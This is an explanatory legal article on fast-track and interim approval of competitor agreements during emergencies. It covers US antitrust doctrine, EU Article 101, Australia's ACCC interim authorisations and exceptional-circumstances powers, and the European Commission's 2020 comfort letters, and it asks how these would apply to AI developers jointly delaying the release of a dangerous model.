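# Expedited and Interim Approval of Competitor Agreements During Emergencies

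## Why rivals seek clearance before acting together in an emergency

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids rival firms to agree on matters each should decide alone, such as prices, customers and how much to supply. Any such understanding, written or not, is a competitor agreement. Many countries let firms seek official permission for competitor agreements that serve the public, but the ordinary process takes months. In wars, disasters and epidemics, governments have shortened it to weeks, days or occasionally hours. Some of these fast procedures give full legal protection. Others give temporary protection while an authority finishes its inquiry, or a letter in which officials say they see no reason to object. Developers of advanced AI have recently become interested in all these procedures, because a joint response to a dangerous model could break the same rules as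 a cartel.

### What the three laws forbid

Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890, the main U.S. law on agreements between competitors, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce". A violation is a felony, punishable by fines of up to $100 million for a corporation, and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. The agreement itself is the crime, and prosecutors need not prove that anyone carried it out, according to a Justice Department manual quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). Firms therefore need clearance before they agree to act together, and a crisis leaves little time to get it.

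Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms, decisions of trade associations and "concerted practices" (coordination that falls short of an agreement) whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include sharing markets and limiting "production, markets, technical development, or investment". A prohibited agreement is automatically void. An agreement is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions: it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress; consumers get a fair share of the benefit; every restriction is indispensable; and it does not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

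The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces Australia's Competition and Consumer Act 2010, lists four kinds of cartel activity: fixing prices, sharing markets, controlling output and rigging bids. Individuals face up to ten years in jail. According to Cooper Grace Ward (2026), an Australian law firm, the Act covers a price agreement based on either its purpose or its effect, but covers an agreement to limit supply or allocate customers based only on its purpose. *Cartel laws and regulations 2026 Australia*, a guide by the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery, explains that the ACCC investigates and sues, but only a court can find a breach and order a penalty.

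Suppose a flood cuts most of the roads into a region where two supermarket chains compete. The chains agree that one will supply the northern towns and the other the southern towns, to avoid wasted lorry trips, and that both will ration rice. Under American law this is a division of territory, a classic illegal agreement. The rationing may also count as an output restraint, which is an agreement among rivals to supply less, or later, than they otherwise would. Under European law the chains are sharing a market. They could argue under the four conditions that the split gets food to more people, but their case would be weak because each town loses all competition between them. In Australia the deal looks like both market sharing and control of output. Even if the chains said their purpose was to feed people, a court could well find that the deal's purpose was to allocate customers, since that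 is how it works, and that feeding people was their motive for doing so.

Suppose an AI developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can materially help someone build a biological weapon. Two rivals are weeks away from releasing models of about the same strength. If the first company holds back alone, it loses customers and the public faces the danger anyway. The three therefore agree that none of them will release until all have working safeguards. This agreement is also an output restraint, and it closely fits the European words "technical development". If the three supply most of the market, the last of the European conditions is also a serious obstacle. They could not avoid Australian law by meeting in California, either. The ACCC gives the example of four foreign suppliers of rubber hose who share out Australian contracts at meetings overseas and can still face prosecution in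 Australia.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Read literally, section 1 would outlaw all contracts, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that courts instead ask whether a restraint is unreasonable. Some agreements are so plainly anticompetitive that courts condemn them without elaborate study of the industry; lawyers call these illegal per se. Courts judge the rest under the rule of reason. They look at the business, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it, and decide whether it promotes or suppresses competition. The Court traced this rule to an English case of 1711, in which a man sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer. The English court upheld the promise. The public lost a potential baker, but only for a time and in one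 area, and such promises make it possible to sell a business for what it is worth.

Most American antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason, Felstead writes, but agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually do not. Under the per se rule, the court presumes harm to competition once the plaintiff has proved the agreement, and evidence of good results is irrelevant. Some kinds of that evidence can win the case for the defendant under the rule of reason.

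The per se rule does not cover every output restraint. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply it because sports teams must agree on some things to play at all, though the Court still found the restraint unlawful. Felstead applied the per se rule and the rule of reason to four ways of arranging a pause in AI development, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed in 2023. If each developer stops on its own, under public pressure alone, there is no agreement and little risk. If the developers contract to stop whenever one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities, they run a considerable risk of per se condemnation. They might instead sign separately with the same outside auditor, each promising to stop when the auditor reports a failure at any of them. Felstead thinks this could still work as an output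 restraint, since one firm's failed test shuts down another firm's research, but that an independent auditor and objective tests would help the firms argue for the rule of reason. The fourth arrangement, a pause that the law requires, does not violate antitrust law.

A measure much milder than a pause may carry the same danger. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that a plan for several companies to offer their new models only to trusted partners at first could resemble an output restraint and so be illegal per se.

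### Why safety is a weak excuse

Escaping the per se rule would not be enough, because the argument AI companies would most want to make, that competition endangers the public, has already failed under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to bid against one another on price. Clients had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing fees. When the federal government sued in 1972, the Society answered that price competition would endanger the public by tempting engineers to do cheap, inferior work on bridges and buildings. The trial judge made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that none was necessary.

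The justices held that the rule of reason considers only effects on competition. The Society argued that its ban protected quality, but the ban could do so only by keeping fees up, so the argument conceded the violation. The justices called it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made, and an exception for dangerous goods would in effect repeal the statute. An industry that believes it would serve the public better without competition must take its case to Congress, which had already exempted farm cooperatives and insurers, among others.

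As a side argument, the Society claimed to regulate only the timing of competition, because clients could still bargain once they had chosen an engineer. The argument would appeal to AI companies, since developers who delay their releases together could likewise say that they will compete later. The Court rejected it because bargaining with a single seller is no substitute for competition between several, and because the test is the effect on competition. Only the second reason applies to a joint pause in releases.

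The judgment leaves a little room for safety agreements. In a footnote, the justices noted that courts had upheld marketing restraints related to product safety, provided that these had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary (subordinate) to the seller's main purpose of protecting the public from harm or itself from liability. A shared test for knowledge of biological weapons might meet both conditions, but a joint delay would have trouble showing that it had no anticompetitive effect.

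Some lawyers nevertheless think existing law can cope. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most cooperation on safety, such as testing one another's models or exchanging incident reports. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts whether AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One trusted the rule of reason to handle legitimate cooperation and noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another replied, in effect, that the engineers' case arguably bars courts from weighing safety against lost competition, and the panelists who trusted existing law offered no way around that problem.

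The disagreement narrows when agreements are separated by what the firms promise to do. Companies that share test methods remain free to release what they like, and they can point to better products as a gain for competition. Companies that promise to delay a release give up that freedom, and the main benefit they can cite is safety, which courts may not weigh under the 1978 judgment. Just Security likewise warns that public safety justifications for such restraints "do not fare well" under the rule of reason. Its authors work through an institute that advised the sponsors of a 2026 bill on the subject, so they are not neutral, but the case law supports them on this point.

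### Who can sue

The Justice Department brings criminal antitrust cases and shares civil enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but others can still sue a company that persuades both agencies not to act. State attorneys general can sue in federal court on behalf of their residents, or use their own states' antitrust laws. Customers and competitors can sue as well, and according to the FTC, private businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits. They filed 844 in federal district courts in 2014, by figures the Justice Department cites, and the annual number over the preceding decade ranged from under 500 to over 1,300.

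Rivals seek clearance because an antitrust violation can expose them to large damages. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, anyone whose business or property is injured by a violation has four years to sue and can recover three times the loss (treble damages) plus a reasonable lawyer's fee. A state that sues for its residents also recovers threefold. If a two-month joint delay cost ten million subscribers $5 each, the loss would be $50 million and the award $150 million. Few people would hire a lawyer over $5, but a class action combines such claims into one suit. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers brought a class action against four AI companies in September 2026 over an alleged slowdown agreement. Plaintiffs might find such a loss hard to prove, but a company's lawyers have to advise it before anyone knows whether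 they can.

Fear of these suits seems to deter even discussion among competitors. Just Security cites testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meserole said that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Just Security acknowledges that rivalry may also explain some of the silence.

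### The ladder of protection

Official approvals differ greatly in value because so many different people can sue. The most valuable is immunity, which makes the conduct lawful, so neither the state nor a private party can sue over it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave this immunity to firms that exchange information about cyber threats, providing that such sharing "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws".

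An affirmative defence is the next weaker form of protection. Plaintiffs may sue, and the firm must then raise the defence and prove that it met the conditions. A firm that succeeds pays no damages, but by then it has paid its lawyers and probably disclosed internal documents. Litigation is also slow. The engineers' case took six years from complaint to final judgment.

A comfort letter gives firms limited protection. In it, an authority states that it sees no ground to act against an agreement the firms have described to it. In the American version, the business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it presently intends to challenge the conduct. Either letter may keep the authority from acting, but a private plaintiff can still sue, and a court may disagree with the officials.

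General guidance gives firms the weakest protection because it tells them how officials view a type of agreement without assessing any particular one. Officials can also withdraw it, as the US agencies did in December 2024 with their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The cyber threat law shows how much more protection a statute can give. In April 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust should not stand in the way of legitimate information sharing, but a statement by federal enforcers could not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Just Security writes that enough doubt remained that Congress had to legislate. The act came 20 months after the statement.

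The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures partial protection. It assures them of review under the rule of reason and lets them limit their exposure to actual rather than treble damages. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect an agreement to pause AI development.

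### Five questions for every procedure

Strong legal protection does little for firms if it arrives after the emergency has passed. They also gain little from a quick letter that the plaintiff most likely to sue can ignore. Five questions help compare what each procedure would offer firms that need to act quickly.

1. **How long do the firms wait for protection?** The count should include the time they need to prepare an application. Since the agreement is itself the offence, whatever they settle before protection starts, they settle at their own risk.
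2. **Who decides, and on what evidence?** A competition authority understands markets. It may have nobody who can judge whether a model really helps to build a weapon, and an official with two days to decide will lean heavily on what the applicants supply.
3. **Against whom does the protection hold?** It may bind only the authority that grants it, or it may also stop state governments and private plaintiffs. Foreign authorities are a separate problem for companies that sell worldwide.
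4. **What becomes public?** Publication lets customers and excluded competitors object. In the AI case it could also tell the wrong people what a model can do before anyone has fixed it.
5. **How does it end?** Protection may lapse on a set date or when an official withdraws it. The firms need to know whether they remain safe for what they did in the meantime, and everybody else needs to know that they will go back to competing.

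## Interim authorisation in Australia

Under Australian law, the ACCC can authorise a competitor agreement, making it lawful in advance, if the agreement is likely to benefit the public more than it harms it. The full inquiry can take six months, so the ACCC can also grant interim authorisation, which gives temporary legal protection during the inquiry. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it often did so within a day or two of receiving an application.

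Authorisation gives firms immunity, even when it is only interim. The ACCC's *COVID-19-related authorisations* (2021), a review of its own work during the pandemic, lists this among the advantages of the Australian system. The immunity is from Australian law only, so a firm with American customers could still face proceedings in American courts.

### From application to final decision

The ACCC's power to authorise conduct comes from section 88 of the Competition and Consumer Act. The Parliamentary Library's briefing *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Responding to Exceptional Circumstances) Bill 2026* (2026) sets out the tests in section 90(7). The ACCC may authorise conduct that is unlikely to reduce competition substantially, but cartels cannot use this ground. Rivals who want to limit output or share out customers must instead satisfy the ACCC that their agreement is likely to benefit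 the public and that the benefit would outweigh the harm.

Under this public benefit test, the ACCC can make a comparison that the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out in the engineers' case. The engineers could have put their safety argument to the ACCC, which would have had to decide whether it was true and whether the gain in safety was worth the higher fees.

Any of the firms involved, or an industry association, can apply for the whole group. The ACCC encourages applicants to talk to its staff first and offers to read a draft. Its online application form, the *Application Notification Request*, requires applicants who want interim protection to give reasons for it. Section 91 of the Act allows the ACCC to grant interim authorisation whenever it considers this appropriate, which is a looser test than the one for final authorisation. The ACCC considers how urgent the conduct is, what harm the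 applicants and others might suffer, and whether the market would change irreversibly before the final decision.

Interim authorisation is easier to justify for cooperation that can be undone. Two dairies that share lorries for a month can go back to using their own, but if they have also shown each other their customer lists, they will still have that information afterwards.

After the interim decision, the ACCC invites public comments, publishes a draft determination, takes comments on the draft and issues a final determination. The Australian Competition Tribunal can review the final determination. The ACCC normally aims to decide urgent interim requests within 28 days, and the Act gives it six months for the final determination.

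A case from the poultry industry illustrates the whole sequence. The state of Victoria was due to restrict meat processors' workforces from 11.59 pm on Friday 7 August 2020. On 6 August, Ingham's, a chicken producer, applied to the ACCC on behalf of itself, two competitors and their trade association. They wanted to coordinate the production, processing and supply of chicken, but not its price. According to a timetable from the ACCC (2020), it granted interim authorisation on 7 August, then issued a draft determination on 24 September and a final determination on 29 October. The final authorisation was to take effect on 20 November, once the time for appeals had passed, and to expire on 31 December.

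The interim protection therefore covered 15 weeks and the final protection only six. When it announced the final determination, the ACCC (2020) noted that the processors had not yet needed to use their permission. It still required weekly reports of any decisions their joint working group made.

### The rush of 2020

The ACCC received 33 pandemic-related applications, about as many as it receives in total in a typical year. Most arrived in the six weeks from mid-March 2020, and every one asked for urgent interim protection. State governments wanted public and private hospitals to coordinate their capacity, so that one hospital might take only COVID-19 patients. Medicine wholesalers wanted to cooperate on shortages, and telecommunications companies wanted to keep their networks running as people began working from home.

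The ACCC published the waiting times for the first 29 applications. It decided two on the day they arrived and ten on the next business day. It decided more than half within two business days and all but two within five. The slowest decision took 11 business days, well inside the normal target of 20. That application appears to have been 7-Eleven's, for arrangements to close some of its shops or shorten their hours. The ACCC did not explain the longer wait, but 7-Eleven, unlike most other applicants, was seeking to reduce supply.

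The ACCC moved quickly partly because it put non-urgent work aside, staff worked late nights and weekends, and specialists in energy, fuel and telecommunications helped with the cases. The commissioners met several times a week instead of the usual once, so that finished cases did not have to wait for the next weekly meeting. The ACCC also saved time by asking fewer questions beforehand and consulting less than usual. It approved broader cooperation than it ordinarily would, since nobody in March 2020 could predict exactly what firms would need to do together.

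The ACCC monitored the firms closely and kept the power to revoke or replace an interim authorisation at any time. Shopping-centre landlords had to report each rent relief measure at least 24 hours before introducing it. Victoria's health department, which had applied on behalf of the state's hospitals, had to send regular updates and name any private provider that joined later. The ACCC did not let any applicants agree on the prices of goods and services. This ban was not clear-cut, because an agreement among landlords to defer or reduce rent changes what tenants pay. The ACCC seems to have tolerated such agreements when they favoured the customer.

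By April 2021 the ACCC had authorised 28 of the 33 applications, and the applicants had withdrawn the other five. It had refused none, but its staff had screened out many proposals in private. In preliminary talks, they told firms which proposals would raise concerns, and the firms revised or dropped them. The ACCC considered some of these proposals opportunistic and others merely "nice to have". This informal screening saves time, but the ACCC does not publish reasons for it, so outsiders cannot tell which proposals it would have refused. They also have to rely largely on the ACCC's own account for evidence that the procedure worked well.

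### The banks' relief package

The Australian Banking Association applied on the evening of Thursday 19 March 2020, and the ACCC granted interim authorisation the following afternoon, according to the ACCC's *Australian Banking Association small business relief package* (2020). The banks wanted to offer a common relief package to small businesses. A business that owed less than $3 million in total, and had kept up its repayments since the start of the year, could stop paying principal and interest for six months. It only had to ask and tell the bank that the pandemic had affected it, which the bank would not check.

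Interest kept accruing during the six months, and on a loan of $200,000 at 5 per cent it would come to about $5,000. The bank would recover this through a longer loan or higher repayments, but could not demand it as a lump sum at the end. Eleven banks, including the four largest, had committed to the package if the ACCC approved it.

Each bank already had a hardship programme and could have deferred repayments without permission. The legal risk came from agreeing with competitors to offer the same minimum support. In its written decision, *Australian Banking Association* (2020), the ACCC accepted that common terms and a single publicity campaign would help business owners learn what support was available. It also thought the market could return to roughly its earlier state afterwards. The package was temporary and applied only to existing loans. Every member of the association could join,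 and any bank could offer its customers better terms, which several had told the association they were willing to do.

The ACCC had less than a day to decide and relied heavily on what the applicants told it. The association supplied both the estimate that the package's definition would cover 98 per cent of Australian small businesses and the information about which banks were willing to take part. This reliance was fairly safe because the agreement set a minimum that the banks were free to exceed. If the association had exaggerated, customers would have gained less than the ACCC expected but probably would not have lost anything. An output restraint carries a different risk because it sets a maximum on what customers can get, so they go without needlessly if the applicants exaggerate the danger.

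The ACCC granted the interim authorisation without first consulting the public, citing the urgent need and the compelling likely benefits. It promised to consult in the coming days and warned that the interim decision did not indicate what the final decision would be. Approving first and reviewing later is a sensible risk when a mistaken approval does little damage and is easy to reverse, as was the case with the banks' package.

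### The supermarkets and the limits of a broad permission

The day after the banks applied, Coles asked for permission to cooperate with its rivals Woolworths and ALDI and with Metcash, a grocery wholesaler. Shoppers were panic buying, and many wanted home delivery. The ACCC granted interim authorisation one business day later, on Monday 23 March. Unlike the banks, which had brought the ACCC a finished agreement, the supermarkets were asking for permission to work one out. The agreement's stated purpose, to keep groceries in supply and distribute them fairly, could cover many kinds of cooperation.

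The ACCC monitored how the supermarkets used this open-ended permission mainly by attending their meetings. They could cooperate only in connection with "authorised meetings", mostly those of a Supermarket Taskforce set up by the Department of Home Affairs. This let the ACCC hear proposals as they emerged and join the discussion, rather than having to reconstruct afterwards what the companies had agreed.

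The interim authorisation did not allow the supermarkets to coordinate their retail prices. The ACCC reasoned that firms did not need to agree on prices to overcome the pandemic's problems, and that price competition mattered as much as ever when many households were short of money. Under a similar authorisation, two chains cut off by a flood could ration rice together, and perhaps divide the towns between them, but each would have to set its own price.

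On 3 September 2020 the ACCC replaced the interim authorisation with a final one, with conditions and an expiry date of 31 March 2021. It too excluded coordination on price, as Australian Competition Law's *ACCC authorises continued supermarket cooperation* notes. The final authorisation was narrower at least in time, because the interim one would have lasted as long as the inquiry. The ACCC limited all its final authorisations from this period to a year or less, so that firms would resume competing as soon as practical.

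Other permissions changed as the emergency developed. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competitor Collaboration in the Shadow of COVID-19* (2020) reported that some applicants had narrowed or withdrawn their requests once they no longer needed to cooperate. But in June 2020, at the state's request, the ACCC revoked the Victorian hospitals' interim authorisation and granted a broader one, which let groups of hospitals plan for outbreaks in their own regions.

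The ACCC sometimes allowed cooperation to continue past its original end date. As March 2021 approached, Coles asked for more time so that the supermarkets could prepare for future lockdowns, and the ACCC granted it through a new interim authorisation. Private Healthcare Australia, an association of health insurers, asked for both more time and a wider scope. The ACCC extended the existing permission but refused to widen it, because the association had not shown that broader cooperation was worth the loss of competition. The association then withdrew its request. Emergency permissions may well attract such applications, since firms that are used to cooperating can usually find other areas in which to do so.

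### Applicants who withdraw before the final decision

The Shopping Centre Council of Australia was among the five applicants who withdrew in 2020. On 3 April it had obtained interim authorisation for landlords to agree on rent relief for small tenants. The federal government then introduced a mandatory code on the same subject. The council withdrew its application on 15 May, saying its members no longer needed their own coordinated scheme, and the ACCC revoked the interim authorisation four days later. Competing landlords had been free to share information and reach agreements on rent relief for more than six weeks, and the ACCC never made a final decision on whether this had benefited the public.

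There is usually little harm in a firm withdrawing its application before the final determination. A final determination settles what firms may do in future, and an inquiry into cooperation that has already stopped would occupy staff for months with no practical result. Firms that withdraw also cannot keep cooperating under the interim authorisation. In the Ingham's case, for example, the interim authorisation would have ended if the company had withdrawn its application, according to Food & Drink Business' *ACCC special cooperation for chicken processors*.

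A short agreement may never face the public benefit test. Firms that need protection for eight weeks can obtain it under the looser interim test, do what they planned and withdraw their application before the ACCC finishes its inquiry. AI developers could easily complete a two-month joint delay this way. Customers who lost money in the meantime would have no claim under Australian competition law. The ACCC could fix much of this problem with little effort by publishing a short report on each withdrawn case that explained what the firms had done under the interim authorisation.

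### New Zealand's provisional authorisation

The ACCC considers New Zealand's system the most similar to Australia's. At the start of the pandemic, however, the New Zealand authority could make only final decisions. Parliament then created a temporary power to grant provisional authorisation, the equivalent of Australia's interim authorisation. As far as the ACCC knew in April 2021, no firm had applied for it.

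Australian firms could use a working procedure in the first week of the crisis, while New Zealand firms had to wait for a change in the law. That delay may be why nobody used New Zealand's new power, though firms may also have found they could manage without it.

### Fuel shortages and a faster route in 2026

The ACCC again decided quickly in March 2026, after conflict in the Middle East had disrupted fuel supplies and left motorists and farmers in parts of Australia running short. The Australian Institute of Petroleum applied late on 18 March on behalf of its members Ampol, BP, Mobil and Viva Energy, the country's four largest oil companies. The ACCC granted interim authorisation on 20 March. The companies could exchange information about supply and coordinate deliveries to relieve shortages, but they could not discuss or agree on price.

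The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, acknowledged a "real risk of harm to competition". Independent distributors buy fuel from the large companies, and a joint plan for scarce fuel could easily leave them out. The ACCC therefore required the companies to follow any government directions on supplying independents, and added conditions to keep independent distribution going.

That same week, the ACCC was investigating alleged misconduct by diesel suppliers. The Australian Institute of Petroleum's *AIP Statement on ACCC Investigation into Regional Diesel Supply* (2026), issued on the Thursday between the application and the grant, called the investigation "an unwelcome distraction". The ACCC evidently saw no conflict between investigating the industry and allowing it to cooperate. PYMNTS reported that the Minerals Council of Australia soon argued for similar freedom to coordinate for mining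 companies, which use a great deal of fuel.

The ACCC also uses interim authorisation outside emergencies. On 1 April 2026 it let Qantas and American Airlines continue to cooperate on trans-Pacific routes while it assessed their application for a new authorisation, according to the Freight & Trade Alliance's *ACCC grants interim authorisation to Qantas and American Airlines* (2026).

In May 2026 the government nevertheless asked parliament for a faster route. It called the existing system "burdensome and slow", according to *Coordination in a crisis*, a note on the reform by the law firm Gadens. Opposition senators were unconvinced. Senator Canavan argued that the existing process could clearly work within 24 hours and called the justification for the bill "very flimsy", according to the Parliamentary Library. On speed, the cases of 2020 and 2026 support him. *ACCC gains fast track exemption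 and authorisation powers in exceptional circumstances* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, gives better reasons for the change, namely that the ordinary tests are not specifically about emergencies and that the ordinary process cannot protect firms for what they have already done.

Parliament passed the bill on 25 May, less than two weeks after its introduction. The new route is available only when the government declares a national emergency or the Treasurer declares "exceptional circumstances". The law does not define this phrase, but the circumstances must be causing significant harm to the economy or consumers, or be likely to arise and cause it. The government intended the Treasurer to be able to use this power before foreseeable harm occurs, according to Insurance Business' *ACCC gets streamlined powers for emergency competition exemptions* (2026). In principle, the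 Treasurer could therefore make a declaration before anyone had misused a dangerous AI model.

After a declaration, firms can apply without paying a fee, and the ACCC can skip its standard consultation. It must be satisfied that the conduct is likely to help with the response or recovery. It must also consider the likely benefit and harm to the public, but need not find that the benefit outweighs the harm. The ACCC also keeps its older powers, including interim authorisation.

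The ACCC can now authorise conduct that took place before its decision, as long as a declaration covers the date of the conduct. Declarations can themselves be backdated, but no earlier than 1 April 2026. Competitors who reached an agreement on the first night of a crisis could therefore obtain protection for that night, but they would be acting without knowing whether the government and the ACCC would later consent.

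The ACCC can also wait until seven business days after the declaration of exceptional circumstances ends to put an authorisation on its public register. The declaration can last six months, and the Treasurer can extend it any number of times, by up to three months each time, so the public might not learn of an authorisation for a year or more. The government argued that in an economic shock, early disclosure of the firms' plans might not be in the public interest. AI developers facing a danger they have not yet fixed could make a similar argument.

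The ACCC soon used its new powers to issue a class exemption, which protects any firm that meets its conditions, even one that has not applied individually. The Treasurer had declared that disruption to global supply chains amounted to exceptional circumstances from 23 June 2026. The exemption covers all sectors until 22 December 2026, according to Australian Competition Law's *ACCC issues first ‘exceptional circumstances’ class exemption* (2026). It is broader than Britain's orders, which each applied to a single sector.

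According to GRC Report's *ACCC Uses New Emergency Powers for First Time* (2026), firms must notify the ACCC before they meet to discuss cooperation, and must bring a competition lawyer whom the ACCC has approved. Afterwards they must report the outcome and submit any plan for approval before they carry it out. If no government convened the meeting, they also need the ACCC's permission to hold it. Rivals acting on their own initiative therefore skip the initial application but still need the ACCC's consent both to meet and to carry out their plan.

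## The European Commission's comfort letters of 2020 and after

Since 2004, the European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition authority, has no longer approved individual agreements on request, so firms have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify for exemption. On 8 April 2020, the Commission sent a comfort letter to an association of drug makers, two days after the association's formal request. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, it was the first comfort letter in almost 20 years.

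The Commission already had two other tools for firms in doubt. A 2004 notice allowed it to write guidance letters on novel legal questions. Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, the law that ended individual approvals, also allowed it to declare on its own initiative that an agreement broke no rule. It used neither in the pandemic and seems never to have issued a letter under the 2004 notice, according to *The European Commission’s comfort letters*, an analysis by another law firm, Hausfeld. Hausfeld suggests the notice may not have fitted because the emergency was new but the legal questions were familiar.

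The Commission had been stricter after the financial crisis of 2008. Neelie Kroes, then the competition commissioner, spoke of showing firms "tough love", as the legal scholar Giorgio Monti (2020) recalls. The Commission's tone probably changed partly because the two crises differed. In a recession, struggling firms have too few customers and want to restrain competition to protect their income. In April 2020, hospitals risked running out of medicines, and cooperation between producers could increase the supply.

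### The Temporary Framework of April 2020

The European Commission's *Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation* (2020) came out on the same day as the letter. In it, the Commission explained how it would assess cooperation to relieve shortages of essential goods and services, and how firms could ask about a particular plan.

The framework dealt only with shortages, mainly of medicines and equipment for COVID-19 patients, but firms from other industries could take part, for example by converting a production line. Law firms disagreed about its scope. Covington described it as covering medical products and related services, while Morgan Lewis reported that it applied to all sectors. The wording favours the broader reading, since it refers to essential scarce products in general and gives medicines as the leading example.

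The Commission graded cooperation largely by how much rivals would learn about one another. It saw no antitrust concern if firms left the work to a go-between, such as a trade association, an independent adviser or a public body, and no firm's individual figures reached its competitors. The go-between could arrange joint transport of ingredients, identify medicines that might run short, add up the industry's capacity and forecast demand in each country. It could then announce the total shortfall and ask each firm privately whether it could help.

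Suppose Italian hospitals need 100,000 more doses of a sedative than four producers plan to deliver. The association tells all four about the gap. One producer privately offers 60,000 doses and another offers 50,000. The association then reports that the gap has closed, without revealing who closed it.

In the riskier kind, producers exchange commercially sensitive information and settle among themselves which factory will make what. This would normally be a problem under Article 101, but the Commission was prepared to accept it during the pandemic if it passed three tests:

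1. The cooperation had to be designed, and objectively necessary, to "actually increase output" in the most efficient way, so as to avoid or relieve a shortage of essential products.
2. It had to be temporary, lasting only while there was a risk of shortage or, at most, for the duration of the outbreak.
3. It could not go beyond what was strictly necessary to deal with the shortage.

Firms also had to document their exchanges and agreements and show them to the Commission on request.

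If cooperation passed these tests, the Commission said, it would either see no breach of the competition rules or give the case low priority. The second assurance is much weaker because it leaves open whether the agreement is lawful.

Encouragement or coordination by a public authority counted in the firms' favour. If an authority made an "imperative request" for temporary cooperation, for instance to organise deliveries so that hospitals could keep treating patients, the Commission said the cooperation "is allowed". Firms in a hurry may have found this the most useful sentence in the document because it did not require them to obtain a letter, although it was only the Commission's view of the law.

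The first test ruled out most output restraints. The Commission expected production of some goods to fall, since a factory that switches to sedatives stops making something else, but it accepted this only as a way to produce more of the scarce goods. It also warned that it would act against firms that used the crisis to limit production at consumers' expense. A joint delay of new AI models would fail the test because it would not increase the supply of anything.

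Firms could seek advice from the Commission orally or through a dedicated mailbox. According to Covington, officials had already been giving oral guidance for some weeks before the framework appeared. When a plan was urgent and its legality uncertain, the Commission could also issue a comfort letter, but only "exceptionally and at its own discretion", and it set itself no deadline. It confined its guidance to projects with an EU dimension and left local ones to national authorities.

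### The letter to Medicines for Europe

Patients on ventilators need large amounts of sedatives, muscle relaxants and strong painkillers, and in early April 2020 the Commission saw an acute risk that European hospitals would run short of them. On 2 April two commissioners, Stella Kyriakides and Thierry Breton, called on the industry to increase production and work together. On 6 April Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug manufacturers, submitted a plan for doing so. The European Commission's competition department replied two days later with its *Comfort letter* (2020).

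Some of the preparation took place before the two days. The association had given explanations before its submission, and the Commission's health department had asked the producers to discuss this kind of cooperation. A group of firms that brought the competition department an unfamiliar plan without such backing could hardly expect as quick an answer.

The producers needed to coordinate because nobody knew how much of each medicine hospitals would use. Buyers were misjudging their needs, and some might place large precautionary orders. If every producer switched to the same few medicines, other medicines would run short. Under the plan, the producers could model demand together, identify stocks and spare capacity, and decide which factory should switch to which medicine. They could supply one another with active ingredients, shift production as demand changed, and possibly coordinate distribution.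 Morgan Lewis noted that this could go as far as market sharing.

The letter did not cover any discussion of prices, or any coordination that was not strictly necessary to improve supply. The producers also had to agree not to raise prices "unduly", meaning by more than their costs might justify. This condition went further than the ACCC's ban on price agreements, because it restricted the price each producer set on its own. A producer could otherwise have profited from the scarcity without any agreement with its rivals. But the Commission gave no figure or method for deciding when an increase was undue, so a producer with rising costs had to guess how much it could pass on without losing the letter's protection.

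Any manufacturer could join, whether or not it belonged to the association. Participants had to keep minutes of all their meetings and give the Commission copies of any agreements. They could exchange confidential information only where this was indispensable. The association or an outside firm would collect each producer's figures and pass on only totals. When producers had to discuss something sensitive directly, they would do so in a forum the Commission controlled. The Commission would also steer the project, with help from the European Medicines Agency and national health systems where relevant.

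The permission had no fixed end date. It would last until the risk of shortages had passed, including during a possible second wave, and the Commission could tell the association when that had happened. The ACCC, by contrast, set expiry dates for its final authorisations.

The Commission had better evidence of the emergency than the ACCC had when it approved the Australian banks' package. The Commission's own staff and the European Medicines Agency had identified the risk of shortages, so it did not have to rely on the producers' account. It did rely on the association's submission for the more contestable claim that cooperation was necessary to increase production efficiently.

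The Commission published the letter only on 29 April, according to Morgan Lewis, so customers and other manufacturers could not look up the terms of the cooperation for three weeks at the height of the emergency. *COVID-19*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale written before the letter was published, had to describe the conditions from reports.

### Who could still challenge the producers

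Based on the facts the association had described, the Commission concluded that the cooperation "does not raise concerns" under Article 101. This conclusion did not make the agreement lawful, and WilmerHale reminded companies that they were still responsible for assessing their own conduct.

The letter protected the producers best against the Commission, which would have found it awkward to fine companies for a plan that it had approved in writing and was helping to run. But the letter contained no explicit promise about fines. Morgan Lewis wrote that the Commission could review or withdraw such a letter if the facts changed, or if the information it had relied on proved incomplete or wrong.

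The letter did not bind national competition authorities, which also enforce Article 101, but the Commission had consulted them before sending it, which made a conflict unlikely. National courts could take the letter into account but had to decide for themselves, and private parties could still sue.

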